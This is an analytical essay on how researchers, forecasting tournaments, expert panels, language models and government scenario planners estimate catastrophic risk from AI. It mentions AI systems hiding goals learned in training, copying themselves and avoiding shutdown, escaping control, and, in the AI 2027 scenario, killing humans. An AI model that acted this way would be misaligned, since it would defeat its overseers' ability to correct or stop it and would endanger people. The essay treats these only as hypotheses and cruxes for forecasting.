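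Wording also affected the researchers' timelines. They gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every job only by 2116, although a job is a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues count such effects as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. They also cite a larger effect in a survey of American college graduates. The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% in one version of the question, but about 1 in 15 million when the question included examples of rare events stated as odds.

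Some critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that people who had given the subject little thought also had a median of 5%. This is a fair reply to the charge that activists produced the result, though nobody knows what the 85% who did not reply would have said. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey invited "baseless speculation" about extinction without saying how it would happen. AI Impacts uses the answers to rebut the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and they are good enough for that, but it does not present them as reliable forecasts.

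People who choose to attend an event on AI risk can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at a Harvard event that used a question from *Thousands of AI Authors*, slightly reworded by the organisers. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

The researchers' median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, so it did not change after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". Researchers were still using the 2023 data for comparison in November 2026.

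### The persuasion tournament

Survey respondents spend about 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire. Beard, Rowe and Fox had wanted a more structured method. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was a large attempt at one. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction methods, recruited 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments before revising their answers.

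Tournament organisers cannot wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded accuracy on short-run questions. As stand-ins for long-run accuracy, it also rewarded writing arguments that persuaded others and predicting what other participants would forecast. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the overall medians, and Grace and colleagues quote the medians for AI. Extinction here means that no more than 5,000 people are left.

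| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

The 3% median is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%. That interval reflects only sampling error in the median, not each expert's own uncertainty.

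The tournament's results also suggest that people who disagree about the probabilities of existential risks may not agree on their ranking either. Superforecasters put extinction by nuclear war at 0.074% and extinction by an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, making nuclear war about seven times as likely. Ord ranked them the other way, estimating the risk from engineered pandemics at about 33 times that from nuclear war. His figures include permanent collapse as well as extinction, but that difference alone seems unlikely to reverse the order. There was more agreement about AI. Experts and superforecasters gave very different estimates of the risk, but both favoured directing extra resources to it.

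Few participants changed their minds, even though the institute paid them to persuade each other. Several later blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject by then, and another wanted calls instead of comment threads. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Recruitment may also have widened the disagreement between the two groups. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement.

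### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI. The sceptical group was made up of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy (which paid for the project) and by other effective altruists. Both groups read, wrote and talked by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

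The two groups in Lohn's example, one sceptical and one concerned, forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said that the arguments were not what had changed their forecasts.

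Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the gap. The groups also gave similar chances that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

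The Forecasting Research Institute traces much of this disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived on their continents. The two groups disagree about which reference class to use, and more facts about AI may not settle that.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. The groups were much closer when asked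 about the chance of extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put it at 30% and the concerned group at 40%, so part of their disagreement about 2100 is about timing.

### The forecasts that came due

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million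 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The experts did better on AI, but the results across all questions don't suggest that they are also more likely to be right about extinction. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. Hickman hoped to use short-run results to find out whose view of AI to trust, but they have so far given her little evidence. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030.

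Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain, so pooling does seem to improve accuracy, at least for questions of this kind. The median still did not beat trend extrapolation, but that method cannot be used for extinction because there is no trend to extend.

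### Why a non-event says so little

The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which then did not happen. Such questions barely distinguish one forecaster from another. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives an event a 0.1% chance, another gives it 1%, and it does not happen:

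- The forecast of 0.1% scores 0.001² = 0.000001.
- The forecast of 1% scores 0.01² = 0.0001.

The second forecaster thought the event was ten times as likely as the first did, but their scores differ by less than 0.0001. Forecasts of 60% and 70% for an event that happens score 0.16 and 0.09, a difference about 700 times as large.

A different scoring rule could widen the gap in points but could not create evidence. If an event forecast at 0.1% and at 1% does not happen, Bayes' rule favours the lower forecast by 0.999 to 0.99, a factor of about 1.009. It would take roughly 250 independent non-events of this sort to favour the lower forecast by ten to one, and extinction offers no such series of trials. A single occurrence would favour the higher forecast by ten to one. The olympiad result is informative about who understood AI progress better because the event did happen. It favours the experts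 by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to one, which is as much evidence as some 145 of these non-events. These ratios quantify Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that scoring hardly penalises exaggerating a risk, and they show that it hardly penalises understating one either.

### Expert panels in 2026

More recent exercises have moved towards repeated questions and less severe disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the American public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the panel's ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate for slow progress, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for rapid progress, where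 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The last column gives their median estimate with no assumption about progress.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

Experts thus judged the danger by 2100 to be five times greater in the rapid-progress world. Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by a factor of five, since the two imagined worlds may differ in other ways, such as how well governments work. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a disaster on this scale occurred.

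The panel's experts put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10%, compared with 20% among experts in the 2022 tournament. The two projects recruited different people, so the lower figure is poor evidence that anyone has become less worried.

The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts here, so they probably don't generally dismiss AI's dangers. Their low 2022 estimates of extinction risk seem to reflect doubt that a disaster would lead to extinction.

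Even a careful panel's forecasts can be hard to interpret because of how the questions are defined. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the round closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released the models. Earlier, in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, readers noticed that the institute had misreported a forecast as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. Experts had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would later say that rapid progress best described what had happened. The institute corrected its report.

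A group at MIT surveyed 272 AI experts using the Delphi technique and published the results in June 2026. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts counted more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or vast damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe. A million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, so their warnings can't be compared with the panel's. The study was more useful for comparing kinds of danger, though it found no consensus there either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks as one of their top three concerns, but only 26.8% did so.

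### Asking the machines

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began to automate its forecasting. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes every week. Each model runs its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard uses the four models that score highest on a general index of AI ability, with at most one from each model family, and takes the median of their forecasts.

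On 10 September the AI models' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are two to three times those of the human experts a few months earlier. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), so the median depends heavily on which models are included. The models also raised their 2030 forecasts by a factor of 1.42 when told to assume faster progress in AI over the next six months.

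The Forecasting Research Institute justifies the project by pointing out that a model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of forecasting questions in July 2026. Models also don't get tired, so they can answer far more questions than a human panel and respond to news at once. But the institute's tournament found no link between accuracy on short-run questions and any particular view of long-run risk, and there is no obvious reason to expect one when the forecaster is a machine. The 12-month and 2030 forecasts are closer to what the benchmark tests, though forecasts of rare events are hard to score. The launch announcement also mixes up two different events by setting Amodei's 25%, which it describes as a chance of human extinction, beside the experts' 2% for a catastrophe.

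The forecasts of four models may not be independent, either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the first of the AI Impacts extinction questions in November. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Kauk does not take the agreement as a sign of accuracy. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and the models had probably learned from much the same published estimates. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, averaging all 241 answers would reduce the error only about as much as averaging two independent forecasts.

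The models on the dashboard can also search the web, so they may retrieve the expert forecasts they are meant to be compared with. Their long-run figures are higher than the panel's, so they are not simply copying it, but they can't serve as an independent check on it.

In Kauk's data, more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This pattern is harder to explain as copying. The more capable models' estimates might reflect information about their own abilities that weaker models lack, or just a different mix of human writing in their training data. Kauk suggests excluding published estimates from a model's training data to see whether its answer changes.

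## Scenarios and public participation

Scenario planners try to avoid the mistake of Harford's mainframe company, which had not seriously considered laptops. The British government and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, both write scenarios for AI without saying how likely each one is.

### How the British government built its scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers and officials, wrote five AI scenarios in 2023 to feed into that November's AI Safety Summit. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the procedure, which drew on more than 70 experts:

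1. The team listed 27 factors that were important to the future of AI and very uncertain, such as whether AI would learn to improve itself. It grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, use and the geopolitical context.
2. For each uncertainty, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On access, for example, either big technology companies would control most systems, or start-ups and open-source developers would have far more of them.
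3. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and threw out combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose a final five that were varied and interesting.
4. The team wrote a story for each of the five, including the events that would lead up to it.

GO-Science scored the results from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

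| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Open access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

None of the five scenarios scores above 3 for cooperation, and all contain serious problems. GO-Science left out mostly benign futures and any new British policy so that officials could test their own policies against the problems. Anyone who took the five as a fair sample of likely futures could easily become too pessimistic.

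GO-Science says that the scenarios are not predictions, and that "plausible" means only that the experts generally felt they could happen. The updated set, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), leaves estimates of likelihood out of its scope and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. But GO-Science already makes a rough judgement of probability when it throws out combinations as implausible, even though it declines to rank the ones it keeps. Other scenario sets, such as appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe*, include probability assessments.

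GO-Science suggests three exercises for officials. In backcasting, they describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress-testing, they try a policy in every scenario to see where it fails. They can also add a sudden shock and see whether the plan still works.

A scheme to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI might work in the 2026 scenario called Slow Burn, where AI mostly replaces junior staff in certain sectors. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work from 2029, and only half of the people it displaces find new jobs. Retraining alone would probably fail there, so officials would learn that they need another policy in reserve, even without knowing how likely Take-Off is.

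Take-Off is also the scenario that comes closest to existential risk. In it, AI systems have picked up hidden goals during training and now control critical systems. GO-Science writes that in the most extreme case these AI systems could threaten humanity's existence.

### The OECD's four speeds

The OECD's scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) combines expert interviews, foresight methods and trend extrapolation, and concludes that progress could stall, slow, continue or accelerate. It assigns no probabilities to these outcomes, and the experts consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace.

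The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adopts all four scenarios and calls contingency planning across several scenarios "essential". It gives each a historical parallel. Stalled AI progress would resemble the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. Accelerating progress would resemble DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially thanks to new techniques.

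The stall scenario, in which progress stops after 2025, was soon out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that in 2025 leading models could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person about 2.5 hours. GO-Science gives a figure of 12 hours for February 2026, the month in which Hobbs and colleagues published their paper. Progress could still stall later, but a planner who still gave all four scenarios equal attention would be ignoring evidence. The scenarios also describe what AI could do without estimating the chance of disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel supplied some of this information when it asked for separate risk estimates under slow and rapid progress.

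### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a different kind of scenario, a single detailed story with two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote it one period at a time, asking what would come next. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of companies and governments.

In the story, a company called OpenBrain fully automates its own programming in early 2027, and its AI systems become superintelligent within the year. In one ending, AI kills all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres (Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). In the other, the developers slow down and keep control.

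Supporting forecasts cover computing power, security, the goals AI might develop, the date when AI can replace programmers, and the speed of progress after that. The forecast of that date is based largely on time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. The AI Futures Project extended the past trend in time horizons until the tasks were long enough for AI to do a programmer's whole job.

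*AI 2027* gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling in that trend would take less time than the one before, and the main criticism was that it had too little evidence for this. Suppose AI can now do one-hour tasks and the horizon doubles every six months. Reaching 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes eleven doublings, or 66 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the same eleven take only 41 months. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 60 months (6 ÷ 0.1), so the model would predict that AI could do tasks of any length by then.

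Kokotajlo and his colleagues now accept much of this. In their *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), they write that the method has "huge weaknesses". People disagree strongly about the shape of the curve, and nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough to replace programmers. They also admit an error in a graph they published.

The AI Futures Project has also graded its story. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace by early 2026. The story predicted that AI would score 85% on a software-engineering test by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The graders calculated the 65% by averaging across categories, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A simple average would have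 given 75%.

By mid-2026 they put AI progress at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, but they had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the rise doesn't clearly show that AI had caught up with the story. They judged most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 to be on pace, though some were vague. One reader noted that companies in the story update their models "frequently", with no indication of how often. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, China merges its AI projects, which had not happened.

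The dates in the story were somewhat earlier than its writers' best guesses. Kokotajlo has said that their timelines already extended past 2027 when they published it, and Eli Lifland, another of the writers, had a median estimate of 2030 for an AI that could outperform human programmers. Their forecasts moved later over 2025 and then slightly earlier in 2026.

The 2026 update relies less on time horizons and more on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles their speed today, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would mean AI could replace them. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

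5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

This points to 2028, but the date depends heavily on the inputs. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold speed-up in a survey, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months from such surveys. Those two figures give nine months. Starting instead from Kokotajlo's lower bound for today's speed-up, 1.04 times, and keeping his five-month doubling time gives almost four years. All these forecasts now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they describe one scenario and leave out the chance that governments intervene.

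### Why a detailed story is improbable

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI automates programming by 2028. If it does, there is a 60% chance that one American company is well ahead, then a 40% chance that China steals its best model, and then a 50% chance that the company ignores signs of hidden goals in its AI. The whole story has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6%, but a reader who can picture every step may find it more believable than the claim about programming alone.

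Experts make this mistake too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion followed by a break cannot be more likely than a break alone.

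Dismissing the danger because the story is improbable would be just as wrong. AI could escape control without any theft, or with two companies evenly matched. If ten such stories each have a 2% chance and no two can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is 20%. Carlsmith's six steps suffer less from this problem because they leave out such details.

Defenders of scenarios reply that a scenario tests a plan and need not be a prediction. A hospital that rehearses for a fire in its east wing on a Tuesday morning doesn't expect that exact fire. The drill shows whether the alarms work and the staff can find the exits. This is a good defence of GO-Science's scenarios. It works less well for *AI 2027*, which is deliberately full of predictions, but that detail gives readers many things to check long before 2030, which a p(doom) estimate alone does not.

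Governments that test plans against scenarios still need probabilities. If a policy fails in one scenario out of five, the amount worth spending to fix it depends on how likely that scenario is. This is roughly why Beard, Rowe and Fox insisted on quantification. GO-Science partly avoids the problem by looking for "low regret" measures that would help in every scenario, such as teaching people to use AI safely. Other choices involve a trade-off. Open release of powerful models could speed up innovation in one future and help criminals in another, and a government has to weigh the two.

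### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe?

Forecasters and scenario writers must both decide which outcomes are bad enough to study. Cremer and Kemp, who worked at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge, argue that a narrow group has made that decision for everyone. They call its outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanists value moving beyond present human biology. Total utilitarians want the greatest total well-being, which favours creating enormous numbers of happy people. Strong longtermists hold that an action's effects on the distant future can matter more than its effects now.

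These beliefs shape the definition of existential risk. Nick Bostrom's influential definition includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. A world in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology would then count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree. They cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. This evidence is suggestive, but neither survey measured the general public's views on extinction.

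Cremer and Kemp also find the field's definitions ambiguous and its categories of risk arbitrary, and say that it has neglected advances in risk assessment elsewhere. For example, some researchers separate a hazard from people's vulnerability and exposure to it, but this work has had little influence. Cremer and Kemp also worry that fear of extinction could help someone justify dangerous emergency measures.

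As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of how a catastrophe could happen from the ethics of why it would be bad. They also want a more varied group of researchers, surveys of what the public values, and deliberative democratic processes to shape policy recommendations. One common process of this kind is the citizens' assembly, in which organisers choose members by lottery, give them evidence from several sides and time to argue, and ask for recommendations. The lottery directly addresses one of Cremer and Kemp's complaints, that the field is elitist. They mean that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce the field's members.

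One reply is that hardly anyone needs a techno-utopian philosophy to think it would be bad if everyone died this century. The 2022 forecasting tournament defined extinction by the number of survivors, without mentioning posthuman futures. The charge therefore applies more strongly to estimates like Ord's, which include the permanent loss of humanity's potential, than to forecasts of extinction alone. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular moral view may be correct, but they object to relying on one such view when nobody knows which is right.

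Public deliberation has limits too. An assembly can say what risks people will accept and for what benefits, but its members have no special insight into whether an AI system will hide its goals. Future generations can't take part, though they have a great deal at stake.

### Thirty-two people consider five futures

GO-Science tried public assessment on a small scale with its 2023 scenarios. The research company Thinks brought together 32 people with varied backgrounds and opinions on AI, in three places, for two workshops each. At the first workshop, held in person, participants discussed the relative importance of safety, capability, use and constraints such as regulation, then considered the risks, benefits and plausibility of each scenario and revisited their priorities. At the second, held online, they checked the researchers' summary of their views and discussed who should act.

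The participants agreed that safety mattered most, and wanted it to come before gains in capability. They preferred the scenario AI Disappoints, and some were happy to accept wasted investment if it meant avoiding danger. One said, "Society is still here, and jobs are still here". Their main worries were mass unemployment, an unfair division of the gains, crime, and the loss of skills and social ties. Of the other scenarios, they thought AI Disrupts the Workforce was inevitable and Unpredictable Advanced AI largely plausible, but disagreed about how plausible Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge was.

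The participants' focus on jobs and fairness gives some support to Cremer and Kemp's view that the public would set different priorities. But the organisers had shown them scenarios about life in 2030, not extinction, and had chosen ones full of problems. That probably made the risks more vivid than the benefits, although participants were already more worried than excited before they read the scenarios. GO-Science acknowledges that the participants were not "informed citizens" as in a full deliberative process, and the experts it consulted wanted a much larger exercise. A group of thirty-two is too small to represent a country, but it can show which concerns a fuller process should cover.

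### Putting numbers on stories

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose using both scenarios and probabilities, with different people responsible for each. They worry that analysts cannot assign a probability to a disaster nobody has thought of, and that people tend to expect only the kinds of disaster they have already seen. In their scheme, one team writes detailed accounts of possible AI disasters. Insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability of each disaster and the losses it would cause. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the process repeats.

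American insurers already do part of this. A federal terrorism-insurance programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, given the time of day, the wind and the amount of radioactive caesium. But it did not ask them to estimate how likely the attack was, which may well be the harder part for AI.

The mathematics comes from insurance. If N disasters happen in a given period and each causes a loss Z, the total loss is:

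X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

In the simplest version, the expected yearly loss is the expected number of disasters a year multiplied by the average loss. An analyst who counts only past events would enter zero for a disaster that has never happened. If underwriters gave that disaster a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $500 billion, it would add $500 million to the expected yearly loss. Carpenter and colleagues use a more general model to show that, under their assumptions, including imagined disasters gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying on history. Their proof about the procedure cannot establish that real underwriters would judge AI disasters well.

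Separating the writers from the underwriters offers some protection against being swayed by a good story, because the person who invents it doesn't also estimate its probability. The underwriters still have to know which details matter. A bomb at that exact corner at 11:00 on one particular Tuesday is extremely unlikely, so a useful estimate has to cover all similar attacks. The method also suits large but survivable disasters better than extinction, because no insurer could pay for extinction.

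Other quantitative models of AI risk use similar arithmetic. To model cyberattacks, an analyst can estimate the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the damage from each success, then estimate how AI changes each figure. If AI doubled both the attempts and the success rate, the expected damage would quadruple. Experiments can supply some of the inputs, but their results go out of date quickly. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 exercise in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference. By 2025, according to GO-Science, AI systems had crossed critical thresholds for the risk of severe misuse.

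*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review published in April, uses forecasts to choose and organise scenarios. Sarma and colleagues had language models draft most of the text under their direction. They compare AI with a war over Taiwan, which military planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. They want governments to do the same for AI futures that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for, including ones in which very capable AI arrives soon.

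They also want forecasters to ask more useful questions. A minister who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. A conditional forecast would give one probability with the policy and another without it. The difference could guide the minister's choice, provided that forecasters were judging the policy's effect and not just the circumstances in which a government would adopt it.

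Sarma and colleagues also propose deciding in advance which signs should make planners revise their assumptions, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. These signs would help planners notice when a scenario had gone out of date, as the OECD's stall scenario did. But they are useful only if enough time remains to act. Sarma and colleagues warn that if the shortest forecasts are right, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late.
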